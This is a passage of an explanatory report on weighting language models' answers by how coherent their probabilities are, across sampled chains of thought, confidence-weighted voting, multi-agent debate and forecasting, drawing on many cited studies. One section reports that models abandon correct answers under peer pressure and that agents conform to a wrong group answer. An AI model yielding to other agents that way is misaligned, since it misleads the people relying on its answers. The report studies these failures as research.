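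Joy's data suggest a possible way to choose between the direct answer and the rebuilt one. The study also measured how often each answer changed when the labels were reordered. On CLINC150, reordering changed Jev's direct answer 6 percent of the time and its rebuilt answer 19 percent. For Laya, the figures were 62 percent and 42 percent. In five of the six combinations of system and dataset, the method less affected by the order was also more accurate. The exception was Jev on TREC, where the two methods were about equally stable. This is only a hint, because each comparison used just 30 texts. The check doesn't require known outcomes, but it measures agreement between repeated answers rather than coherence.

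### When to correct, when to weight and when to do both

Correction makes the most sense when a user needs a whole set of forecasts, such as a candidate's chances of winning by several different margins, because the guarantee applies to that whole set. Correction also takes almost no extra computation once the linked answers exist, and every model keeps its full weight in the average.

If only one forecast matters, nearest-set correction is harder to recommend. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that using the same model calls to rerun the main question would help more. If the linked answers already exist, the correction should probably give the direct answer more than equal weight. A user with many resolved questions can also train a model to reread the reasoning, which gave the largest gains in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

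Whether to discount a model's incoherent answers as well as correct them depends on why they conflict. Suppose Amira knows a great deal about flu but forgot to check that her probabilities for an event happening and not happening add up to 1. Correcting the numbers is enough, and discounting them would throw away good information. If she was guessing, the corrected numbers are still guesses and should get less weight. One incoherent pair of answers isn't enough to tell which case applies. A model that breaks many different coherence rules across several runs is more likely to be generally unreliable, so its corrected answers deserve less weight.

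Correcting the answers first and then applying moderate coherence weights therefore suits an ensemble whose members differ widely in quality and have no track record. When the members are about equally good, a plain average of their corrected answers is safer because it keeps the full benefit of averaging out their different mistakes.

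## Can sampled chains of thought be weighted by coherence?

Sampled chains of thought can be weighted by coherence, but the model must first answer extra questions about each chain. Searches of arXiv in early December 2026 found no study that tested such weights. The closest tested methods weight chains by the model's confidence or by how reproducible their answers are. Most reported accuracy gains over a plain majority vote were only a point or two, although discarding most of the chains sometimes gained much more.

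### A majority vote measures agreement

A language model samples its words partly at random, so it can write many different chains of thought for one question. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed sampling several chains and returning the most common final answer. They called the method self-consistency, but it is a majority vote that measures agreement among samples.

If each sampled chain of thought ends in a single answer, it has no other answer to contradict. Every chain then has an incoherence score of zero and gets equal weight, so a coherence-weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

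Good weights could greatly reduce the number of chains that need to be sampled. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that chooses between two answers and is right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote needs 40 chains to be right 90 percent of the time, but fewer than 10 would be enough if correct chains had twice the weight of wrong ones.

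Weights could also help on questions where voting lowers accuracy. If a model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 chains from each of two small models for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single chain, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose by about 3 and 4 points, respectively, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

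*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, so each model's parameters stayed the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38 to 51 percent. But reasoning cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the chains were right, from 37 to 14 percent on average. A weighting scheme for reasoning models therefore has fewer questions to correct, but the wrong answers it must outvote are more often identical.

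### How to give a chain an incoherence score

The most direct way is to ask the model for more probabilities while the chain is still in its context:

1. Let the model finish the chain, and record its answer.
2. Make several copies of the text so far and add one question to each. The questions ask for the probability that the answer is right, that it is wrong, that a rival answer is right, or that some implied claim is true.
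3. Calculate the chain's incoherence score, ι, from these probabilities.
4. Turn ι into a weight, and add up the weights behind each final answer.

The copies keep the follow-up answers separate, much as spacing related questions did for the students. They also require little extra computation. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' set-up, the computer stores its work on the chain, so for each follow-up question it reads only about 20 new tokens and writes one, while the chain itself usually has hundreds.

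The implied claims can include the chain's own steps. Suppose the answer follows from three steps, and the model gives each a probability of 0.95. The chance that at least one step is wrong is at most 0.15, so a coherent probability for the answer is at least 0.85. If the model gives the answer only 0.60, the four probabilities are incoherent.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces DINCO, the closest existing method. The model writes several rival answers and rates its confidence in each one separately. For example, a model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 percent to a birth year of 1980 and 60 percent to 1990. DINCO divides the confidence in the main answer by the total, here 120 percent, which gives 50 percent. It doesn't rescale when the total is below 100 percent, because the true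 answer may not be on the list. A separate classifier reduces the influence of rivals that overlap with each other or don't contradict the main answer.

On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's totals tended to be higher when its answer was wrong, so incoherence was a sign of error. With ten model calls, DINCO's confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.155, compared with 0.244 for the share of samples that agreed with the answer. That share still scored worse with 100 samples. But DINCO corrects the confidence in one answer instead of weighting several chains. Its results show that incoherence helps identify questions the model gets wrong, but they don't show that it helps identify the better of two chains on the same question.

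Checks that use negation need care. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models were right 68 to 71 percent of the time on affirmative questions, but only 29 to 58 percent on negated ones. A high ι may therefore mean only that the model misread "not". This would add noise to the weights if the effect varied from chain to chain, but if it added the same amount to every chain's ι, exponential weights would keep their ratios and the vote wouldn't change. Checks that compare rival answers avoid the problem because they don't need negation.

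Some other scores for chains of thought are easy to mistake for coherence scores. *FACT-E* (2026) scores a chain by repeatedly asking a model whether the chain is sufficient to reach the correct answer, then averaging the probabilities of the model's positive judgments. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) measures agreement between chains by estimating how likely each step of one chain is to contradict other sampled chains.

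| How to score a chain | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Ask for probabilities of its answer, the negation, rivals and implied claims | Probabilistic coherence |
| Ask for the answer's probability again in other words, with the chain still in context | Probabilistic coherence |
| Ask whether its steps support its answer | The model's judgment of the reasoning |
| Reword the question and sample a new chain | Agreement |
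| Compare its steps with those of other chains | Agreement |
| Ask how confident the model is in its answer | Confidence, which is a single number and so always coherent |

Two systems from 2022 had already used conflicts between a model's statements to choose its answers. Maieutic prompting, from Jung and colleagues, had a model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then explain those explanations. ConCoRD, from Mitchell and colleagues, collected candidate answers to several related questions and used a second model to judge which were compatible. Both then searched for the true-or-false labels or answers that best fitted the model's confidence and the logical links between statements. They are precursors of coherence correction more than of weighting, since they corrected a set of answers and didn't rate whole chains.

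### Five chains, two questions

Suppose five chains answer "What is the capital of Australia?" Three answer Sydney and two answer Canberra, which is correct. The model gives separate probabilities for Sydney, Canberra, and "Sydney or Canberra". The first two should add up to the third. The weights use the exponential function with β = 10.

| Chain | Final answer | P(majority answer) | P(minority answer) | P(either) | ι | Weight |
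|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.173 | 0.177 |
| 2 | Sydney | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.202 | 0.133 |
| 3 | Sydney | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.115 | 0.315 |
| 4 | Canberra | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Canberra | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.029 | 0.749 |

Sydney wins the plain vote by three to two. Canberra, the correct answer, wins the weighted vote by 1.749 to 0.625, with 74 percent of the weight. Correcting the probabilities but weighting them equally would still favor Sydney, with an average of 0.52 to Canberra's 0.43.

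Suppose the question is a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Chains 1 to 3 do the algebra and reach the correct answer, 5 cents, but the model still gives a fair amount of probability to the tempting answer of 10 cents when asked about it separately. Chains 4 and 5 subtract a dollar and reach 10 cents, with follow-up probabilities that fit together well. If the numbers are the same as before, the weights are too, and the weighting moves the vote from the right answer to the wrong one.

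Nothing in the probabilities distinguishes the two cases. The minority answer wins only when β is above about 2.75, so a smaller β keeps the correct majority answer on the second question, but it also keeps the wrong one on the first.

### What other weights have achieved

Taubenfeld and colleagues ran the most extensive test with favourable results, using nine models of 2 to 123 billion parameters and four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. After each chain, the model rated whether its answer was correct, which gave a confidence c. The chain's weight was proportional to exp(c/T), where T is a tuning parameter. This is the exponential coherence weight with c in place of −ι and 1/T in place of β.

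The best version used the probability the model assigned to the answer being correct. With ten chains, it raised accuracy by 1.1 percent relative to a majority vote. Majority voting took an average of 18.6 chains to match it, so weighting required 46 percent fewer chains. The researchers tuned T separately for each model, using a tenth of the questions and their correct answers.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the best-calibrated confidence measure was the least useful for voting. A calibrated score can be the same for every answer to a question, so it may not help choose between them. They therefore measured how often a correct chain scored higher than a wrong one on the same question. The measure that did best on this test ranked the correct chain higher 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. To be useful as a weight, an incoherence score would also have to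 separate correct chains from wrong ones on the same question.

Discarding chains can have a much larger effect than weighting them. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by how sharply its probabilities favoured a few candidates for each next token. They drew 512 chains per question and compared a plain vote, a vote weighted by each chain's average confidence, and a weighted vote among only the tenth of chains with the most confident endings. These are some of their results on mathematics contests.

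| Model and contest | Plain vote | All chains, weighted | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, weighting every chain never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Keeping only the most confident tenth of chains did better than the plain vote in 11 combinations and worse in three. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models being confident in wrong answers. HMMT has only 30 problems, so the 4-point loss there is about one problem and the 14-point gain is about four.

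A version that stops unpromising chains early used 44 to 85 percent fewer tokens than the plain vote on the mathematics contests, and its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher. Coherence weights couldn't save tokens this way if the follow-up questions could only be asked after a chain was finished.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, looked inside the model instead. For each answer, they measured how similar the model's internal activations were across the chains that reached it. They then combined this similarity with the answer's share of the vote:

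score = λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × share of the vote.

The tests used four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four multiple-choice benchmarks, and 6 or 12 chains per question. Average gains over majority voting ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 points, and the largest single gain was 4.0 points. These figures cover only questions on which the chains disagreed, so the gain over all questions is smaller. The method also requires labelled questions for choosing λ and access to the model's activations.

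Jiang and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, judge which of two groups of chains reasoned more coherently. One version of their similarity measure matched DeepSeek-R1's choice 82 to 99 percent of the time, and the other only 45 to 73 percent. Yet the two versions improved accuracy by similar amounts, so it is unclear whether the gain came from chains that read as coherent.

The strongest recent results come from rerunning the end of each chain. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off each chain after three quarters of its length and had the model finish it again. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad problems, correct answers reappeared 66 percent of the time and wrong ones 22 percent.

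Giving extra weight to answers that reappear can rescue a correct minority. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a share π of chains is right, and right and wrong answers reappear at rates r and s. A chain whose answer changes gives equal weight to both answers, so only the chains whose answers reappear affect the result. With many chains, the correct answer wins if

πr > (1 − π)s, which means π > s/(r + s).

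At rates of 66 and 22 percent, the correct answer needs just over 25 percent of the chains instead of 50. In practice, the method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to nearly match plain voting's best accuracy. The method checks whether a chain's answer is reproducible, so it measures a form of agreement.

### Why the gains may not carry over

Althoubi's results are much less encouraging. The study tested seven kinds of confidence weights on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight chains per question. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat majority voting. The weighted vote and the majority vote chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time.

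Althoubi's results don't rule out the small gains that Taubenfeld and colleagues found across thousands of pooled questions. Each of Althoubi's tests used between 83 and 500 questions, too few to reliably detect an improvement of 1 percent. Althoubi also didn't test discarding chains, the method that gave Fu and colleagues their large gains. But a user who weights eight chains from a current reasoning model should expect very little improvement.

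The same signal can even change direction. In Althoubi's smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign that it was correct when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), switching from plain to confidence-weighted voting changed accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 or −0.8 points, depending on how the model was trained. Anyone using coherence weights would therefore need to check, on problems with known answers, that a low ι predicts correct chains for their model and setting.

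Combining chains from several models may help, but the evidence is limited. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) took chains from four models and favoured answers whose steps appeared in several of them. With 12 chains per question, accuracy was 69.9 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for majority voting. With four chains, the two methods were practically equal in accuracy.

### Follow-up answers that fit too well

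One problem with scoring a chain by its follow-up probabilities is that the model's later answers tend to fit the chain and answer already in its context. Bahuguna looked at chains from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the most common answer. In at least half of them, the model's probability for the option it chose was more than 700 million times its probability for the next most likely option. On the same question, wrong chains were about as likely as right ones to have a very large gap between these probabilities.

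If the model is that certain after every chain, it will probably give the chain's answer a probability near 1, and its rivals and its negation probabilities near 0. Every chain will then have an ι close to zero because of incidental coherence, so the weights will be nearly equal.

Leaving the chain out of the context would make the follow-up answers independent of it, but they would also be much the same for every chain, so they couldn't be used to decide which chain to trust. A possible compromise is to cut the chain off before its conclusion and ask for the probabilities there. Iwase and colleagues' results suggest that a model's answer is often not yet settled at that point, since most of the wrong answers on the science problems changed when the model finished the chain again. Nobody appears to have tested this compromise.

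Even good scores can't remove an error that all the chains share. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that more samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer. Taking more samples doesn't make the model more likely to produce a correct answer. Weighting also has little effect when the sampled answers are nearly identical, as they were in 95 percent of one model's repeated stock forecasts.

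### When a program can check the answer

If a program can check the answers, its result is a much stronger signal than coherence. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a two-line program can test both answers. A 5-cent ball means a $1.05 bat and a total of $1.10, while a 10-cent ball means a total of $1.20. The program identifies the right answer regardless of how many chains support it or how coherent their probabilities are.

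A reliable checker can pick out the right answer if even one chain is correct. If each chain has a 10 percent chance of being right and the chains err independently, 20 chains will include a correct one 88 percent of the time. In a vote, the correct answer would still usually lose to a common wrong one.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each question in a trivia benchmark, and gives an idea of the possible gain from better selection.

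| How to choose among the 16 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The single most confident answer | 77.75% |
| Majority vote | 78.59% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 79.05% |
| A correct answer whenever there is one | 87.19% |

Confidence weights achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain over majority voting, and choosing only the most confident answer did worse than voting. Programs can't check most trivia answers, but they can check computer code and formal proofs, where much of the last row's advantage is achievable. However, a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a proof checker confirms only the formal statement it receives, which may not match the original question.

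Coherence weights are more useful where no such check exists, as with forecasts of future events. A forecasting chain also ends in a probability instead of a single answer, so its follow-up probabilities are less likely to cluster near 0 and 1. Coherence weighting would have to beat the plain average of repeated forecasts, which worked better than nearest-set correction for GPT-5.1.

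## Can debating models be weighted by coherence?

Debating models can be weighted by coherence, but it is better to measure coherence before the discussion starts, because afterwards the models may have copied one another's numbers. The closest published test dropped forecasts that contradicted the forecaster's own arguments, and the remaining forecasts were usually more accurate. It is less clear whether the models should debate at all, since a vote without discussion often does as well or better.

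### Discussing a question and arguing a side

"Debate" can mean two different setups. In a group discussion, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, then vote or average. In a debate before a judge, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or another model decides which is right.

Coherence weights make sense for group discussions, because each model's task is to give the right answer. In a judged debate, a model defends its assigned side, whatever probability it would give if asked directly. Suppose one model has to argue that Adams will win an election, and another that Adams will lose. The first gives probabilities of 0.95 for a win and 0.05 for a loss, and the second gives the reverse. Both pairs add up to 1, so both models have an ι of zero and get equal weight, and the weighted average is 0.50. If one model's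 numbers did conflict, that would show only that it argued less consistently, and coherence weights would favour the more skilful arguer even if it was on the wrong side.

If several models judge the same debate, a user can still weight the judges by asking each one a set of linked questions afterwards and checking how coherent its answers are. But the judges have all read the same arguments, so one misleading argument could affect them all. The user can also question the debaters separately, without assigning them a side. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites work by Khan and colleagues in which debate exposed factual errors that a single model would have repeated. That is a good reason to let a judge read the debate, but not to average the debaters' probabilities.

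### Dropping forecasts that contradict their own arguments

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, check whether a forecast fits the forecaster's reasons. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect arguments for and against an event, and have each forecaster vote on them. An argument that the forecaster agrees with gets a strength of 0.5, and one without a vote gets 0. Disagreeing with an argument turns it into an argument for the other side.
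2. Combine the arguments on each side. Two arguments with strengths a and b have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).
3. Calculate the strength of the whole case as 0.5 + 0.5 × (strength for − strength against).
4. Keep the forecast only if it is on the same side of 50 percent as the strength of the case. If the arguments balance exactly, the forecast must be close to 50 percent.

When a language model is the forecaster, it writes the arguments and rates them itself instead of voting. In one case, Mistral 7B rated an argument for an event at 0.6 and an argument against it at 0.4. These ratings gave the case a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6, but the model forecast a 40 percent chance. The method dropped this inconsistent forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

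This method doesn't test whether forecasts obey the rules of probability, so a model could give 70 percent to both an event and its opposite and keep both forecasts if it found good arguments for each. It also removes forecasts instead of weighting them, so in the Mistral case forecasts of 51 and 99 percent would have counted equally. Gorur and colleagues leave weighting by degree of coherence to future work.

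The first test of the method involved 169 visitors to a London science festival in June 2024. The benchmark was a betting market for the first two questions and Metaculus for the third. The last column divides forecasts at the benchmark instead of at 50 percent.

| Question | Benchmark | All forecasts | Kept, dividing line at 50% | Kept, dividing line at benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England wins Euro 2024 | 20% | 38.1% (83 people) | 39.0% (31) | 34.9% (27) |
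| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 60.7% (54) | 61.4% (25) | 63.3% (6) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 59.8% (38) | 65.1% (20) | 77.0% (6) |

When the benchmark was the dividing line, the average moved towards it on all three questions. This is weak evidence, because two of those averages come from only six people. Some of the movement may also be automatic, since anyone whose arguments balanced had to forecast close to the benchmark to stay in the average.

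The test on language models was much larger, with 595 questions from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 2,923 possible answers. The table shows how often each model was right when it wrote one argument for each side. The figures for dropped forecasts are calculated from the others.

| Model | All forecasts | Kept | Dropped | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 80% | 73% | 55% |
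| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 78% | 71% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 80% | 53% | 59% |

The dropped forecasts were less accurate for every model, so a conflict between reasons and forecast was a sign of error. When the models wrote several arguments for each side, accuracy rose by 4 points for three of them but did not rise for Mixtral.

But the kept and dropped forecasts concern different questions, and the dropped ones may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't show which of several models to trust on one question. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because if each question had one correct answer, a forecaster who said no to all 2,923 would have been right about 80 percent of the time.

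Gorur and colleagues also showed people how a fictitious forecaster, Alex, had voted on the arguments, then asked whether they agreed with Alex's forecasts. The 46 of 100 participants who passed the attention checks made 184 judgments.

| | People agreed with Alex | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule accepted Alex's forecast | 44 | 12 |
| The rule rejected it | 76 | 52 |

People and the rule gave the same verdict in 96 cases, or 52 percent. Unrelated verdicts would have matched about 44 percent of the time. People often accepted forecasts that contradicted Alex's reasons, though they agreed with the rule somewhat more often when the arguments were more complicated. A forecasting site that adopted this filter would therefore remove many forecasts its users considered reasonable.

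### What discussion adds to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared discussion with a majority vote on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Five copies of one model answered each question. In the vote, they never saw one another's answers. Depending on the type of discussion, each copy read all the others' answers, read only some, or relied on a central copy to combine them. The table gives average accuracy.

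| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each reads some others, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central copy, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central copy, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

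Voting had the best average for both models. With Qwen, its lead came entirely from the arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of open discussion scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.2 and 73.4 percent. With Llama, voting led even without arithmetic. With a larger Qwen model (32 billion parameters), no form of discussion beat voting on either of two benchmarks. Most forms scored within about a point of voting, but on school mathematics, discussion through a central copy scored 11 to 14 points lower.

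Choi and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Each agent (one copy of the language model) keeps a count for every possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. In each round, it adds one for every answer it reads. If the other agents are also right 60 percent of the time, five answers add an average of 3 to the right count and 2 to the wrong one. The counts become 6 and 4, so the chance is still 60 percent. In general, if the counts total a and the agent reads N answers that are each right with probability p, its new chance of being right is on average

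(ap + Np)/(a + N) = p.

Any single discussion may help or hurt, but the average doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale. Individual agents' measured accuracy did stay nearly flat over the rounds. Discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, so a vote afterwards has fewer independent errors to cancel out.

In the model, agents only count answers and can't recognise a better argument. That may be too pessimistic when agents have different expertise. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and programmer, open discussion scored 84.2 percent on medical questions and voting scored 82.4 percent, a difference of only about five questions. On school mathematics, voting still easily outscored discussion.

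Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that agents should discuss only the questions where discussion is likely to help. One agent answers first, and others join only if it assigned a low probability to part of its answer or spread its probability over many alternatives. The results below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems.

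| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Discussion among three | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Discussion only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The method solves only four more problems than voting, but it saves many tokens. An incoherence score might also work as the trigger for a discussion, since it would only have to identify hard questions.

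### Giving better answers more influence

Discussion can improve accuracy if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues estimated the possible gain by preventing any agent that had reached the correct answer from changing it. After five rounds of open discussion, Qwen's average accuracy was 83 percent with this rule and 71 percent without it. The rule requires the answer key, so they also tried two versions that used the majority's answer as a guide. These scored 75 and 76 percent, better than ordinary discussion but slightly below a plain vote.

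Confidence is another possible guide. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider the other agents' ratings. Five copies of a model discussed each question for five rounds. These are average accuracies over six benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
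| Ordinary discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Discussion with confidence ratings | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied starting answers, no ratings | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied starting answers and confidence ratings | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied starting answers, trained without ratings | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Comparing the last two rows gives the fairest estimate of what confidence adds, because the agents in both had training and varied starting answers. The difference is about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. Unlike coherence weights, the training requires questions with known answers.

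To vary the starting answers, the researchers sampled ten and chose the five that differed most. This raised the share of discussions that began with at least one correct answer from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. Without confidence ratings, however, accuracy was only about 5 points higher than in ordinary discussion for Qwen and 3 points higher for Llama. The agents often failed to choose the correct answer even when it was among the starting answers.

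Coherence weights could replace the confidence ratings. Suppose an agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If the right answers come from more coherent agents and count double, its chance of being right rises to (3 + 6)/(5 + 8), or 69 percent. If the wrong answers count double instead, it falls to (3 + 3)/(5 + 7), or 50 percent. The weights therefore help only if the more coherent agents are right more often on the question being debated.

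It is also better not to apply the same weights in both the discussion and the final vote. If coherent agents have more influence during the discussion, the other agents' final answers already reflect what the coherent agents said. Giving the coherent agents extra weight in the vote would exaggerate their errors as well as their knowledge.

### When models give in to the group

Copying is a serious problem because a model may abandon even an answer it gives reliably. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When misleading context was added, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 percent. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read that its peers agreed on Jacob Palis.

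Other researchers describe the same problem. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues on "silent agreement", in which agents give in to the majority's answer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* cites Pitre and colleagues, who found that social pressure can lead agents to agree on a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model's knowledge of related facts predicts which answers it will keep. For each of 2,000 facts, they wrote roughly eight related questions, such as questions about other parts of a person's career. A fact's score depended on how often the model answered both the main question and the related ones correctly. Among facts that the model always got right on its own, they compared the 35 percent with the highest scores to the 35 percent with the lowest.

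| Model | Fall in accuracy under peer pressure, highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

This supports the idea that a set of linked answers contains information that repeated answers to one question don't. But the score measures whether the related answers are true, not whether they are coherent. A model with a consistent but false picture of someone's career would get a low score here but a perfect coherence score. The experiment would have to use coherence scores to show whether they also predict which answers a model will keep.

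*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families finish a discussion with probabilities outside the range of the group's starting ones. Conformity alone can't explain this, because agents that only moved towards one another would stay within that range.

### Measuring coherence before the discussion

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess from the election example are models that discuss their forecasts. Before the discussion, only Ruth is coherent, and the exponential function with β = 10 gives Ruth about 80 percent of the weight. If Sam and Tess then adopt Ruth's three numbers, all three models have an ι of zero and equal weights, so we can no longer tell from the scores which model was coherent on its own. The same would happen if all three adopted coherent but badly wrong numbers from a fourth model.

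Even without copying, a shared conversation makes coherence easier. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on groups of linked forecasting questions. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and coherence rule had violations in more than half of the cases. When they answered in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 percent of the cases and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30. A discussion, like a single chat, shows a model its earlier answers.

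If coherence is to be a sign of knowledge, the scores should therefore come from answers that a model gave on its own. A suitable procedure would be:

1. Ask each model the main question and several linked questions in separate sessions, and calculate its ι.
2. Let the models discuss the main question.
3. Ask each model for its final probability without showing it the others' final answers.
4. Average the final probabilities, using the weights from step 1.

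The result should be compared with the weighted and unweighted averages of the answers from step 1. If those do as well, the discussion wasted tokens. The weights will matter less if the discussion has brought the models' answers closer together.

Existing discussion systems may already collect some of the necessary data. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), different models give a probability for every possible answer in each round, including a first round before they see each other's answers. But the system rescales each set of probabilities to add up to 1, which hides whether the original numbers did. When it can't read a model's response, it gives every option the same probability, so the response would score perfectly on a check that the probabilities add up to 1. Scoring coherence therefore requires saving the original numbers and leaving out unreadable responses.

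### Scoring how a model changes its mind

A discussion also allows a different test, which is whether a model changes its probability by the right amount when it learns something new. Bayes' theorem says how far a probability should move:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if A is false).

The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of "not A". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

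Suppose a model gives Adams a 0.40 chance of winning. In separate sessions, it gives a certain favourable poll a 0.60 chance of appearing if Adams is going to win and a 0.20 chance otherwise. Another model then reports the poll. The old odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 and the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.20 = 3, so the new odds should be 2, which is a probability of 0.67.

| Probability after the poll | Change in log-odds | Share of the implied change |
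|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.67 | 1.10 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 2.60 | 237% |

The model's error is the gap between the actual change in log-odds and the implied one. This also tests coherence, since a coherent model's four numbers would all come from one probability distribution. The test could expose some conformity, because a model that jumps to 0.90 has moved much further than its own estimates justify. It could also reveal double counting. If a second model mentions the same poll, the probability should stay at 0.67, but a model that counts the poll twice would raise it to 0.86.

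In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one item, the model was told that a speaker liked "social observers", and the researchers measured how this changed the model's probability that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. For each of 6,460 combinations of evidence and alternatives, they compared the change with the one implied by the model's own likelihoods. The table shows the smaller and larger models they list for three families.

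| Model | Correlation between actual and implied changes | Size of actual change relative to implied change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.66 | 38% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.74 | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1 billion | 0.67 | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 48% |
| Falcon 3, 1.7 billion | 0.59 | 30% |
| Falcon 3, 10.3 billion | 0.69 | 35% |

Larger models generally did better, but every model updated too little. Imran and colleagues score models by the correlation, which would be a poor basis for weights because a model that always updated by exactly a third of the correct amount would still get a perfect correlation of 1.

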